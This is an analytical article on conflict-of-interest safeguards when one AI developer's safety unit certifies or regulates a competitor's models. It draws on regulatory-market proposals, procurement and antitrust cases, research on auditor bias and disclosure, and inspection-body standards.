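# Conflict-of-interest safeguards when an AI company's safety unit certifies or regulates other companies

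## The proposal and the organisations involved

Companies that build advanced AI systems employ safety units, teams that test those systems for danger and design safeguards. A safety unit normally works only for its parent company. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, which first circulated in December 2019, suggested that the people in these units could also supply regulatory services to other AI companies. Some of those customers would be the parent company's competitors. This creates a conflict of interest, because the parent company stands to gain or lose from the unit's decisions.

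Suppose that Company A and Company B both sell general-purpose AI models, often to the same customers. Company B has built a new model and wants a certificate that it meets a set of safety requirements. Company A's safety unit has the staff and testing tools to examine the model, so Company B pays it to do so. Company A will face a stronger rival if the unit approves the model, and will keep customers it might otherwise have lost if the unit refuses or takes three extra months. The unit must also look closely at a product whose workings Company B has good commercial reasons to hide from Company A. Company B, meanwhile, is paying the unit and wants it to approve the model. The unit's staff may be honest, but an outsider who reads the certificate cannot easily tell whether these pressures affected the result.

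### Testing, certification and regulation

Discussions of AI safety often conflate several kinds of checking that differ in who does them and what follows from a bad result. Company B's own staff test the model first. They know the system best, but Company B decides what they look for and how much of their findings to publish. In an outside evaluation, Company B gives another organisation access to the model and asks it to test for particular dangers. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), the journal version of the earlier paper, notes that the research groups METR and Apollo Research do this work for AI developers. In 2023, the developer Anthropic hired Gryphon Scientific, a scientific consultancy, to examine whether Anthropic's systems could speed up the building of biological weapons. An evaluator reports what it found and need not say whether the result is good enough.

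An audit compares records, controls and practices with a stated standard, so it often concerns the organisation as much as the model. California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. They define a covered AI audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems an AI system needs to comply with state law, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

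A certifier examines a product or an organisation against stated requirements and declares whether it meets them. That declaration can be no more useful than the requirements. Hadfield and Clark complain that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, obliges a business to adopt an AI policy, assess impacts and keep records, but leaves the technical detail to the business itself. Company B could in principle satisfy such a standard and still release a dangerous model.

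In accreditation, a higher body examines the certifier in turn and formally finds it competent and impartial. For example, medical device regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single audit report from a private auditing organisation, and the programme they share audits these organisations.

Regulation, unlike all of these, imposes requirements that a company must meet whether or not it asked for them, and the regulator can penalise a company that fails. Regulators are usually government agencies. A private regulator is a non-government body that holds a government licence to regulate the companies that buy its services. California has created a weaker version, the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the state designates to assess AI systems or their developers. Developers don't have to hire an IVO, but doing so may help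 them in court, because an audit under the law is relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from the developer's model.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the two Californian laws, explained her reason in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, saying "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework". Company A's unit would be assessing a rival, which is a different problem. Its seriousness depends on the unit's role. If the unit is one evaluator among several, Company B can publish another evaluator's assessment alongside an unfair report. But a private regulator that can impose requirements could keep Company B's model off the market.

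### Regulatory markets

Clark and Hadfield start from two weaknesses in existing arrangements. Governments lack the technical knowledge to turn words such as "fair" and "robust" into something engineers can measure. Industry has more of that knowledge, but nobody elected it to decide how much risk the public should bear. The 2026 article calls these the technical deficit and the democratic deficit. The proposed market should reduce both by splitting regulation into two parts.

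The government decides what outcome it wants and leaves the method open. For self-driving cars, the outcome might be a number, such as a maximum accident rate, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. Private regulators, which may be businesses or non-profits, then invest in ways of achieving it, including written rules, inspections, and software that analyses data from the cars to detect risky behaviour. The government licenses regulators that can show their approach achieves the outcome. Every company in the field must by law buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator, but it chooses which one and may switch. The regulator can impose requirements and collect fines under its contract with the company and authority from the government. The government keeps checking results, and a regulator that falls short may lose its licence.

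This differs from self-regulation because the company does not set the goal and cannot opt out. It also differs from the certificate that Company B wants from Company A, which may rest only on a private contract.

The design depends on regulators competing on cost and efficiency but not on leniency. Clark and Hadfield argue that they would, because each must achieve the outcome the government sets to keep its licence. This works best where the outcome is easy to measure. For example, accident figures would reveal a lax regulator of self-driving cars. Several of the dangers that worry people most in advanced AI are rare or have not happened yet, so a government has much less to measure.

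The main example in the 2026 article is the use of red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, to help stop people from using AI models to make biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group would grant licences based on whether a company's work justifies high confidence that a model can withstand the best available attempts to extract help with making these weapons. The experts would decide what "high confidence" means and revise their view as they learned more. This is a sensible way to begin, but in the early years the licence would depend much more on expert judgement about methods than on a measured outcome.

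The 2019 paper expresses the hope that expertise will move out of large companies into new ventures, as it often does in technology, and suggests that OpenAI's own safety and policy team could become a start-up in the regulatory market. The team would turn its research into tools, prove to governments that the tools work, and sell them to AI companies that the law required to submit to oversight. The paper adds the condition that private regulators must be "neither formally nor informally controlled or captured by targets", where targets are the organisations that government seeks to regulate.

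The condition forbids Company B from controlling the body that examines it. Company A also builds AI models, so it is a target too, and on a literal reading a safety unit under its control could not serve as a private regulator for anyone. The condition requires institutional independence, meaning that the regulator is neither controlled by nor materially dependent on anyone with a stake in the result.

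Clark and Hadfield both had ties to the AI industry. Clark worked at OpenAI when the first paper appeared, and Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, listed OpenAI among her affiliations. By 2026 Clark was at Anthropic, which he co-founded, and Hadfield was at Johns Hopkins University. Both versions list these affiliations on the first page. The affiliations do not make the argument wrong, but AI companies might well prefer choosing their own regulator, possibly a former colleague, to answering to a new government agency.

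In April 2024, thirty-three experts met for a day at the Schwartz Reisman Institute, which Hadfield had directed, to work out how to put Hadfield and Clark's proposal into practice. The institute's summary, *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, lists what still needs work: technical expertise in government, licensing and insurance arrangements, and pilot projects. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies develop standards, evaluations and audits, and names Hadfield and Clark's proposal as one of its biggest inspirations.

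### Why use a company's safety unit

The main argument for the proposal is that a safety unit already has the expertise and tools to examine other companies' models. Much of the expertise on the dangers of AI is inside AI research laboratories, and Clark and Hadfield observed in 2019 that corporations housed almost all of these laboratories. A safety unit has already tried to break models like Company B's. It also has tools that are expensive to develop, such as red-teaming methods that use one machine-learning system to search for odd strings of text that bypass another's safeguards. An outside body starting from nothing would have to build or buy all this before its first examination.

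Public bodies also find it hard to outbid AI companies for engineers. Clark and Hadfield compared Alphabet, Google's parent company, which spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, with the US National Science Foundation, whose whole budget that year was about $6 billion. They admit that such data are coarse, and neither figure is for AI alone. Selling services would also give safety work an income. The 2026 article cites an estimate from Georgetown University that only 2 per cent of AI research concerns safety, and suggests that investors would fund better tests if there were a market for them. Finally, public rule-making moves far more slowly than AI development, whereas a safety unit already exists and could begin with the next model.

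These are good reasons to want the people and their tools, but weaker reasons to leave both in Company A's hands. Clark and Hadfield wanted expertise to move out of the corporations, and some of it has. Beth Barnes, for example, worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. By 2026, Hadfield and Clark described developers as moving from entirely internal red teams towards outside groups. Each capable outside evaluator reduces Company B's need to turn to a competitor. Company A's unit may still have daily contact with unreleased models and the computing power to study them, which an outside group may lack.

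The intellectual property lawyer Maya Medeiros raised an early objection in *A new model for regulating AI*, a 2020 Canadian article in National Magazine. She called regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies come to control their regulator, "a real risk" and added that the "necessary independence is not visible here."

Clark and Hadfield do not answer her directly in the article, which quotes their paper instead. In the paper, they concede that private regulators might help their customers cheat to keep their business. They say governments must therefore monitor results and be able to take licences away. They add that rival regulators would have a motive to expose cheating, and that an agency might have to watch five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. They accept that none of this works if the government lacks the capacity or the will, and they cite the credit rating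 agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning.

The reply deals with a regulator that is too lenient with its client, but Company A's unit might instead be too strict. An accident may eventually reveal that a certifier passed a bad model, but blocking a good one produces nothing a government could measure. Company B could switch to another regulator if there were one. Clark and Hadfield themselves doubt that several regulators could survive in a field with only two or three developers. Company B would have even fewer options if the regulators were those same developers' safety units.

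### Inside the company, owned by it, or separate

If the unit stays inside Company A, reporting to Company A's managers and paying its fees into Company A's accounts, its independence rests on internal rules. The most important is a firewall, meaning barriers that stop information, instructions or staff from passing between the unit and the rest of the company. The 2019 paper allows for this arrangement. Its worked example is checking whether attackers can fool the AI models in commercial drones. The paper suggests that, in such a limited field, enough safeguards for data and independence could be put in place for existing safety teams to try serving outside customers. It also describes how companies could form a consortium before any law existed. In an arrangement very close to Company A certifying Company B, the consortium would set criteria and authorise regulators, including units inside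 its own member companies, and would later hand oversight to a public agency.

Company A could instead turn the unit into a subsidiary. Company B would then contract with a separate legal entity that has its own directors and accounts, but Company A, as the owner, could normally still choose those directors and take the profits. Clark and Hadfield do not discuss subsidiaries specifically. They say that regulators affiliated with a regulated company would have to ensure independence and protect confidential data and trade secrets, but they do not say how.

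The unit could also leave the company, as in the suggestion about OpenAI's team. Clark and Hadfield argue for this most directly in their discussion of Boeing, whose own employees did safety certification work on behalf of the US aviation regulator before two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. They write that a start-up spun out of a manufacturer would not face the same conflict as employees whose managers order them to approve an aircraft quickly. A spin-off removes the managers' control, but the old parent company may still hold shares in the new firm, and the firm still needs fees from its clients.

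The 2026 article drops the drone example and the accompanying passages about units that stay inside their companies. It also omits the sentences about OpenAI's team and about formal and informal control. It describes independent technology firms and people now working in technology companies who would set up their own businesses. These authors therefore support the arrangement between Company A and Company B only in a few sentences of the first version, all conditional on safeguards that the paper does not describe.

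## The conflicts of interest a competing certifier faces

A person or organisation has a conflict of interest when it has a duty to judge fairly and also a reason to want a particular result. Company A's safety unit has one as soon as it agrees to examine Company B's model. The unit is biased only if its verdict differs from the one a disinterested assessor would reach on the same evidence. Misconduct requires a deliberate breach of duty, such as a manager at Company A telling the unit to hold back its report until after a product launch. A unit with a conflict may therefore still reach the right verdict, and its verdict may be biased even if all its staff are trying to be fair.

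The US government has to draw these distinctions when it buys services. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which rules on protests from companies that lose federal contracts, did so in *Protests of OCHAMPUS Contract Award for Managed Health Care* (1995). The office that ran the military's health insurance had hired a consulting firm, Lewin-VHI, to help evaluate bids for a contract worth more than $2.5 billion. The winning bidder, QualMed, planned to give Lewin-VHI's sister company a subcontract worth about $183 million. GAO had no evidence that Lewin-VHI's evaluators were biased, and it accepted their integrity. It still recommended that the government end QualMed's contract, because it presumes harm from any significant conflict that isn't avoided or adequately mitigated.

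The alternative to this presumption, which may look unfair to honest evaluators, is to wait for proof that is rarely available. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), a review of research on financial auditing, compares blaming a conflict for one fraudulent audit with blaming smoking for one smoker's lung cancer, because each case has too many other possible causes. An outsider would likewise struggle to tell whether a conflict caused a three-week delay to Company B's certificate.

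### Five kinds of conflict

GAO sorts conflicts of interest in federal contracting into unequal access to information, biased ground rules and impaired objectivity. Certifiers also face conflicts from reviewing their own work and depending on fees. These overlap with impaired objectivity but are worth treating separately.

A contractor has unequal access to information when it learns, through its work for the government, information that would help it win a later contract. Company A's unit would see Company B's model before release. It might learn the launch date, the model's weak points and how Company B trained it, and Company A could use any of this to plan its own products. GAO treats unequal access as a problem of competitive advantage alone, and the unit could seriously harm Company B in this way even if it judged the company fairly.

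Biased ground rules arise when a firm helps write the rules under which it will compete. Company A's unit might, even in good faith, set a pass mark that Company A's own models happen to reach, or require a safeguard Company A has already built. Carnegie Mellon University describes research by the economist George Loewenstein and others in which doctors and financial planners showed motivated bias about conflict-of-interest rules for their own fields.

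In July 2024, the news outlet Pirate Wires accused Dan Hendrycks of a conflict of interest over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside audits of large AI models. Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, an AI safety tools company that launched publicly while the bill was before the legislature. Pirate Wires alleged that he could profit from a market he had helped to create, and that Gray Swan's tools could come to define what counted as safe. Hendrycks replied that the bill's audits would check whether a company had done what it said it did, not whether its testing was good enough. He added that Gray Swan did not plan to offer such audits and that, as an adviser, he had no part in any such work. Pirate Wires answered that auditors would still need data from tools like Gray Swan's,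 and that the company's website called him a co-founder. Hendrycks then announced that he would give up his equity and keep advising the company without pay. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

Pirate Wires showed that Hendrycks had an opportunity to benefit, but not that he had shaped any clause to suit Gray Swan. It also corrected its claim that a new state agency would designate the auditors. Hendrycks removed his financial interest from then on by giving up his equity, but he had already held both roles for months. Company A cannot take an equivalent step, because it cannot give up its own products and remain an AI developer.

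Impaired objectivity is the conflict that most distinguishes a competing certifier from an ordinary one. Company A gains or loses from the unit's verdict, which may bias the unit's judgement. Making the unit a subsidiary would not help under GAO's approach, because GAO does not distinguish between a firm and its affiliates in cases of impaired objectivity or biased ground rules. GAO has also called barriers to communication "virtually irrelevant" to impaired objectivity, whatever their effect on leaks. It still applies the category, and in *A Square Group, LLC* (2024) it upheld a protest because an agency had not reasonably considered the winning bidder's plan for mitigating such a conflict.

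In self-review, the unit has to judge its own earlier work. Suppose it advised Company B on how to stop its model from helping with biological weapons, and Company B then asks it to certify the result. A bad verdict would embarrass the unit even if the two companies did not compete. Accounting firms that sold consulting to the companies they audited had much the same problem. Moore and colleagues recount a letter that Arthur Andersen's lead audit partner wrote for Kenneth Lay, chairman of the energy company Enron. In it, Lay told the US securities regulator that the investing public benefited from Andersen doing both jobs for Enron.

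Finally, the unit depends on Company B's fees, which usually pulls it towards leniency, while rivalry often pulls it towards harshness. These pressures won't necessarily cancel out. For a large developer, the fee would probably be tiny compared with the sales at stake.

### Too harsh or too lenient

When an AI company certifies a competitor, a sceptical reader doesn't know which way to adjust the verdict for bias. The direction is clear when a company pays its own auditor, because the auditor has an obvious reason to be lenient.

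The unit can most easily be harsh on a competitor by delaying certification, without failing the model. It can ask for another round of red teaming, query the results and then wait for a specialist to become available. Each step might be reasonable, and a careful unit with no stake in the outcome might do the same.

Company A could also benefit from being lenient. In a field with only a few developers, Company B's unit may be the one that examines Company A's next model, and each company would know that judging the other strictly could bring strict treatment in return. Even without such an exchange, the unit's decisions set precedents for Company A's own models. If the unit decides that Company B's model is too capable in biology to be released safely, Company A will struggle to release a similar one. When Company A has already built an expensive safeguard that Company B lacks, a strict precedent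 will hurt Company B and do Company A little harm. But if Company A's next model has the same weakness as Company B's, Company A will want the unit to be lenient.

### The Hydrolevel case

In 1971, an officer of the American manufacturer McDonnell & Miller used a standards body, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), against a new competitor, Hydrolevel. The US Supreme Court set out the facts in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982). ASME is a non-profit that publishes engineering codes, and 46 states had adopted its boiler code. McDonnell & Miller had for decades dominated the market for a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel entered the market with a version that included a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over Brooklyn Union Gas, a longtime McDonnell & Miller customer.

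John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. After he and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and they worded it to draw a negative answer. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, as was routine. He wrote the reply himself and treated it as "unofficial" so he did not have to consult the rest of the subcommittee, and an ASME employee signed it without checking. The reply implied that a time delay was dangerous, although a device with a delay could be safe if the installer placed it high enough. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

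Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later from a former customer. After it complained, ASME conceded in June 1972 that the code did not forbid time delays, but added a warning that James had suggested, and customers stayed wary. After a newspaper article in 1974, ASME investigated and cleared all its officials without discovering that James had helped write the original question. His part became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975, almost four years after the letter. Hydrolevel sued, but before the trial it had sold everything, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

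The companies connected with James and Hardin settled, which left ASME as the defendant. The Court held that ASME was liable under antitrust law for what its agents had done with apparent authority, even though they had acted to benefit someone else. Apparent authority means that outsiders could reasonably take the agents to be speaking for ASME. The majority reasoned that ASME was best placed to stop people from abusing its reputation, and that excusing it for not knowing about the abuse would encourage it to supervise its volunteers as little as possible.

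James got the answer he wanted through ASME's ordinary procedures, without anyone falsifying a test, because he had a say in how the question was worded and a friendly colleague answered it. A consortium of AI developers that let Company A's staff interpret its safety criteria would run the same risk, and its own investigation might well find no wrongdoing.

### How large a penalty would deter

The Court also defended treble damages, under which a successful claimant recovers three times its loss, partly on the ground that they deter. Some invented figures show how much deterrence a competing certifier might need. Suppose that each day Company B's model stays off the market is worth $3 million to Company A. A ten-day delay is then worth $30 million. Suppose also that there is a 5 per cent chance that anyone will expose the delay as deliberate. Company A gains nothing on average from cheating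 only if

0.05 × penalty ≥ $30 million,

so the penalty must reach about $600 million. If Company B also lost $30 million, treble damages would come to $90 million, and Company A would expect to pay only $4.5 million of that on average. When one side's gain equals the other's loss, treble damages deter only if the chance of exposure is at least one in three.

This calculation leaves out several factors, some of which would make Company A easier to deter and others harder. Its unit would lose clients, and perhaps its licence, if anyone exposed it, so a smaller fine could be enough. But Company A can choose how long the delay lasts. A three-day delay would be worth only $9 million, but if the chance of exposure fell to 1 per cent, the necessary penalty would rise to $900 million. That penalty might exceed what the company could pay, or arrive years later, when the manager who made the decision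 may have moved to another job. Moore and colleagues add that people tend to risk a larger loss later rather than accept a certain loss now.

A very large penalty could also make an honest unit afraid to delay an approval. If a court had even a 1 per cent chance of mistaking a justified ten-day delay for sabotage, a $600 million penalty would add $6 million to the expected cost of the delay. That may well be more than the unit earns from the examination, which would give it a strong reason to approve Company B's model quickly, whether or not the model was safe.

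### Can any competitor be impartial?

The sum also assumes that someone at Company A is deciding whether to cheat. Psychologists have given reasons to doubt that bias usually works like this, and those reasons support a more sweeping argument, that no competitor can certify impartially:

1. Company A gains or loses by the verdict on Company B.
2. The evidence about an advanced AI model leaves room for judgement.
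3. People judging ambiguous evidence lean towards the conclusion that suits them or their side, usually without noticing.
4. They cannot correct a lean that they do not notice, and the threat of punishment does not correct it for them.

Company A plainly has a stake, and belonging to the company may be enough to bias its testers, even if they have no stake of their own because they earn fixed salaries and own no shares. Lewin-VHI's evaluators were in roughly that position. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that affiliation with an interested party easily influenced people's judgements, even private judgements that they had clear incentives to make objectively. This suggests that they believed what they were saying.

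Some evaluations require more judgement than others. Counting how many of 500 fixed questions about pathogens a model answers requires little, while deciding whether a model could withstand the best available attack requires a great deal. GAO concluded that nothing could have mitigated Lewin-VHI's conflict, partly because the evaluation was largely subjective.

Moore and colleagues' review of auditing reports no new experiment but draws on extensive earlier research into unconscious bias. People with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more critically, and professional auditors do the same. People are also readier to approve a slanted proposal from someone else than to make one themselves, which matters if Company A's unit mostly reviews safety documents that Company B has written. Moore and colleagues suggest that small concessions then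 build up. For example, an auditor lets a doubtful practice pass one year, accepts a worse one the next year to avoid admitting the first mistake, and by the fourth year is helping to hide both. The same could happen to a unit that certifies successive versions of a model.

The accounting researchers Koch and Salterio tested 144 German auditors, each with at least four years' experience of signing audit opinions. According to Newswise, they gave the auditors versions of a case containing errors and difficult judgements, and encouraged them to consider it from the perspective of the client or of their own firm. Auditors who felt more affinity for the client proposed smaller corrections to its accounts. The Smith School of Business's *Auditors Dilemma* reports that pressure from the client and from the auditor's own firm each reduced the scrutiny of aggressive accounting. Pressure from the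 firm is the closer parallel to pressure from Company A's managers. However, these auditors were judging clients, not competitors. It is an inference that an assessor would be unconsciously harsh to a rival, but a reasonable one if people lean towards what their own side wants.

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. Moore and colleagues doubt that legal threats do much against unconscious bias, but they think other remedies are possible. They suggest that people reason more self-critically when they must answer promptly to experts whom they respect and whose views they cannot guess in advance. Arthur Andersen had an internal group that was supposed to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled it on Enron. Moore and colleagues therefore want legal protection for such groups. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, despite its title, limits its claim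 of impossibility to "current institutional arrangements".

An outsider should therefore not assume that a competitor's verdict is impartial, especially when the unit has to exercise a lot of judgement, though the argument does not prove that every competitor's verdict will be biased.

### Ethics, reputation and repeated dealing

Many of the professionals in Company A's safety unit probably care more about preventing disasters than about the company's sales. Engineers have long sat on committees that write standards for their employers' products. The American Society of Civil Engineers, in *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011), calls this ethical and valuable where the committee balances the interested parties, the members disclose their interests and everyone acts in good faith. Company A's unit would lack that balance because it would decide alone.

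A certifier's sincere belief that it is objective is also weak evidence that it is. In 2000, Gary Shamis, who chaired a committee of the American accountants' institute, told the securities regulator that "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being". He may well have believed it. Moore and colleagues note that doctors deny just as firmly that drug companies' gifts affect their prescribing, despite ample evidence that the gifts do.

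A reputation for sabotaging rivals would soon leave Company A's safety unit without clients, but only if clients can find out that a verdict was wrong and have another certifier to go to. Even then, Company A might accept the loss of a small certification business to protect a large product business.

Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reports an experiment in which he and his co-authors recruited 261 people and paired advisers with estimators, who had to guess the sale prices of four houses near the university. The pairs stayed together for all four rounds, and everyone learned the true price after the second and third rounds. The true prices averaged about $190,000. Advisers paid for accurate estimates suggested about $204,000 on average, while those paid for high estimates suggested about $236,000. The second group inflated their advice in every round, so keeping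 the same partner and seeing real prices did not stop the exaggeration. However, four rounds is little time to build a reputation, and the estimators could not change advisers.

In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy describe an experiment in which advisers had to compete for clients. They conclude that such competition may make mandatory disclosure of conflicts unnecessary. This supports relying on reputation where there are many certifiers and clients can soon check their advice, but neither condition is likely when a few AI developers certify each other.

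If two developers repeatedly certify each other, the threat of retaliation could also restrain a harsh unit. If Company A treats Company B badly this year, Company B's unit can retaliate next year. But the same threat discourages justified strictness. Over time, the two developers may learn to be fair, or they may just as easily learn to go easy on each other, which would benefit both at the public's expense.

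### Why disclosure may not help

Company A could publicly disclose that it competes with Company B and let people judge the certificate with that in mind. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every conflict-of-interest policy includes disclosure. Disclosure is cheap and requires nobody to give up any business.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* how disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. They asked 147 students to play either advisers or estimators, and the estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that the values lay between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate,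 and the estimators knew this. The other advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Half of the estimators paired with these advisers saw a prominent note about the adviser's incentive.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
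| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators seemed to discount the advice more once they knew about the conflict, but not enough to offset the added exaggeration, and their errors grew. The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate to compensate for the discounting they expect, and may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) later studied both mechanisms in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. In the house-price experiment, disclosure likewise raised the average suggestion from about $236,000 to $255,000.

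The coin experiment has weaknesses. The estimators' loss of pay (p = 0.052) and the advisers' gain (p = 0.07) both narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants also tended to underestimate the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. Cain acknowledges this problem and designed the house-price experiment partly to avoid it. Other laboratory studies have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier findings, but the point applies to Company A's unit, whose staff may sincerely believe their verdict.

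The students at least knew that their advisers wanted a high guess. Someone who reads that Company A competes with Company B has reason to be suspicious of the certification decision, but does not know whether to treat a pass as too generous or a refusal as too harsh.

How much a disclosure reveals also depends on who writes it. In the military health insurance case, the companies with the conflict wrote the document describing it. They gave the subcontract's value only as a percentage of earnings, omitting the $183 million figure. They stated that Lewin-VHI and its sister company shared no officers or employees, although the two had the same corporate secretary, and they did not mention that three of the four directors on each board were the same people. GAO found no intent to mislead, but it ruled that letting a firm decide how to describe and resolve its own conflict was unreasonable,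 however honest the firm might be.

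## When the law lets a competitor's unit certify

Lawmakers and standards bodies have settled some conflicts of interest in advance instead of leaving firms to resolve their own. They have done this mostly for physical products such as pressure vessels, telephones and electrical equipment. They disagree about how much institutional independence a certifier needs and whether a competitor's unit can ever have enough.

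### The standard for inspection bodies

ISO/IEC 17020 is an international standard for inspection bodies, which examine products, installations or services and determine whether they meet requirements. Its 2012 edition sorted these bodies into three types. IAS's *Understanding ISO/IEC 17020 Handbook* (2021), a training text from a US accreditor, quotes the clauses for each:

- A type A body must be "independent of the parties involved". It cannot design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items it inspects, and it cannot be part of a legal entity that does.
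- A type B body is a separate part of a company with an interest in the items, and it supplies inspection services "only to its parent organization".
- A type C body is also part of an interested company, but it may sell its services to outsiders.

A safety unit that tests only its own company's models resembles type B. Once Company A's unit starts selling its services, it resembles type C. IAS explains that a type C body may inspect items similar to those its parent organisation makes, "which may therefore be regarded as competitive". So the standard allows the arrangement between Company A and Company B.

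The safeguards specific to type C are modest. The body must ensure "adequate segregation of responsibilities and accountabilities" between inspection and its other activities, and whoever designed or made an item normally cannot inspect it. The second rule would not protect Company B, because nobody at Company A designed Company B's model. Someone asked European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditors, whether a type C body could share a department and its head with people who design similar items. The association replied in *Question 44.2 C type inspection body and organization* (2022) that a company designing similar items could house such a body. It repeated the rules on segregation and impartiality but did not say whether sharing a head of department was acceptable.

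Those general rules on impartiality are more demanding. They require every type of inspection body to look for threats to its impartiality and eliminate or minimise them. IAS lists competition between the client and a person hired for the work as one such threat. Company A's unit would therefore have to show an accreditor how it had dealt with its parent company's stake in the result. The accreditor could accept a written policy or demand much more.

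Type C inspections also "cannot be classified as third party inspections", a term for inspections by someone independent of both the maker and the user. A buyer or regulator who wants third-party inspection can therefore reject them. European Accreditation's *Question 32.7 Other standards* (2016) says that the owner of a certification scheme decides which types of inspection body the scheme will accept. Accreditation would make Company A's unit eligible for some work, but a buyer, regulator or scheme owner would still have to decide whether a competitor's inspection was good enough.

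The three types are being phased out. ISO (2026) published a third edition of the standard in March 2026 that has only two, type A and type non-A. The *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) by NATA, Australia's accreditor, reproduces the new clauses. A type A body must now stay out of the design, manufacture and supply of the items it inspects "or similar competitive items". The 2012 clause mentioned only the items inspected, although accreditors already read this to mean the whole category of product, not just the particular item inspected. The new wording makes it very hard to argue that Company A's unit is independent because it had no part in building Company B's model.

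Every other body is now type non-A and must meet conditions much like those for the old type C. ISO says the change reduces ambiguity. It also removes a useful distinction, because units that inspect only their own company's products now share a label with units that inspect rivals' products. Both sets of labels will be in use for some time, since *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, from the British accreditor UKAS, gives inspection bodies three years to move to the new edition.

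Company A might try to reach type A by turning the unit into a subsidiary. The standard normally excludes a body that shares an owner with a manufacturer, but makes an exception where the owners have "no ability to influence the outcome of an inspection". According to guidance that IAS reproduces, owners have such influence if they can:

- affect which inspectors work for a particular client;
- affect decisions on whether an item conforms;
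- affect inspectors' pay, or the payment for a particular job;
- introduce different working practices for a particular job.

ILAC's *Application of ISO/IEC 17020:2012 for the Accreditation of Inspection Bodies* (2020), guidance from the global association of accreditors, sets a yes-or-no test. An inspection body fails if it belongs to the same legal entity as a manufacturer, whatever its internal controls. Controls can, however, address links between separate legal entities. A unit inside Company A would therefore certainly fail, while a subsidiary could at least try to show that Company A had no influence. GAO makes no such allowance for affiliates when it assesses impaired objectivity.

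### In-house bodies and notified bodies in the European Union

EU product law is stricter. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) is a template whose provisions EU lawmakers can copy into laws on particular products. Article R21, in the version in force in January 2020, lets a manufacturer use an accredited in-house body for some of the checks on its own products. The body must be a separate part of the business, report in a way that ensures its impartiality, and "supply its services exclusively to the undertaking of which it forms a part".

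This rule allows an obvious conflict of interest, since the in-house body assesses its own employer. But the damage is limited because that body can take part only in a few simpler procedures, and everyone knows that the manufacturer is checking itself. Under this rule, Company A's unit could examine Company A's products but not Company B's.

Where EU law requires an outside assessment, the manufacturer goes to a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved and reported to the European Commission. The European Parliament and Council require a notified body to have legal personality and to be "independent of the organisation or the product it assesses". It must not design or make the products it assesses, or do anything else that may conflict with its independent judgement, such as consultancy.

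The Decision does not specifically mention competitors. A subsidiary of Company A could argue that it had designed nothing belonging to Company B and had no ties to it. The general clause on conflicting activities would probably defeat this argument, but a regulator would have to decide whether it did.

The Decision allows a certifying body to belong to a trade association of manufacturers if it demonstrates that it is independent and has no conflict of interest. A consortium of AI developers might prefer this to certification by a single rival, because members can check one another and no member alone benefits from a harsh verdict. But they may still share an interest in keeping newcomers out.

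### Testing laboratories in American workplaces

Many US workplace safety rules require employers to use equipment tested and certified by a laboratory that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has approved. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory* requires each laboratory to be "completely independent" of the employers who must use tested equipment, and of the manufacturers and vendors of the equipment it tests.

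OSHA has interpreted this rule with some flexibility. OSHA (1995) explained that an organisation financially independent of manufacturers, vendors and users must do the analysis and make the decision. The laboratory could still use a manufacturer's own test results, because the rule did not require a "rigid barrier" between the two.

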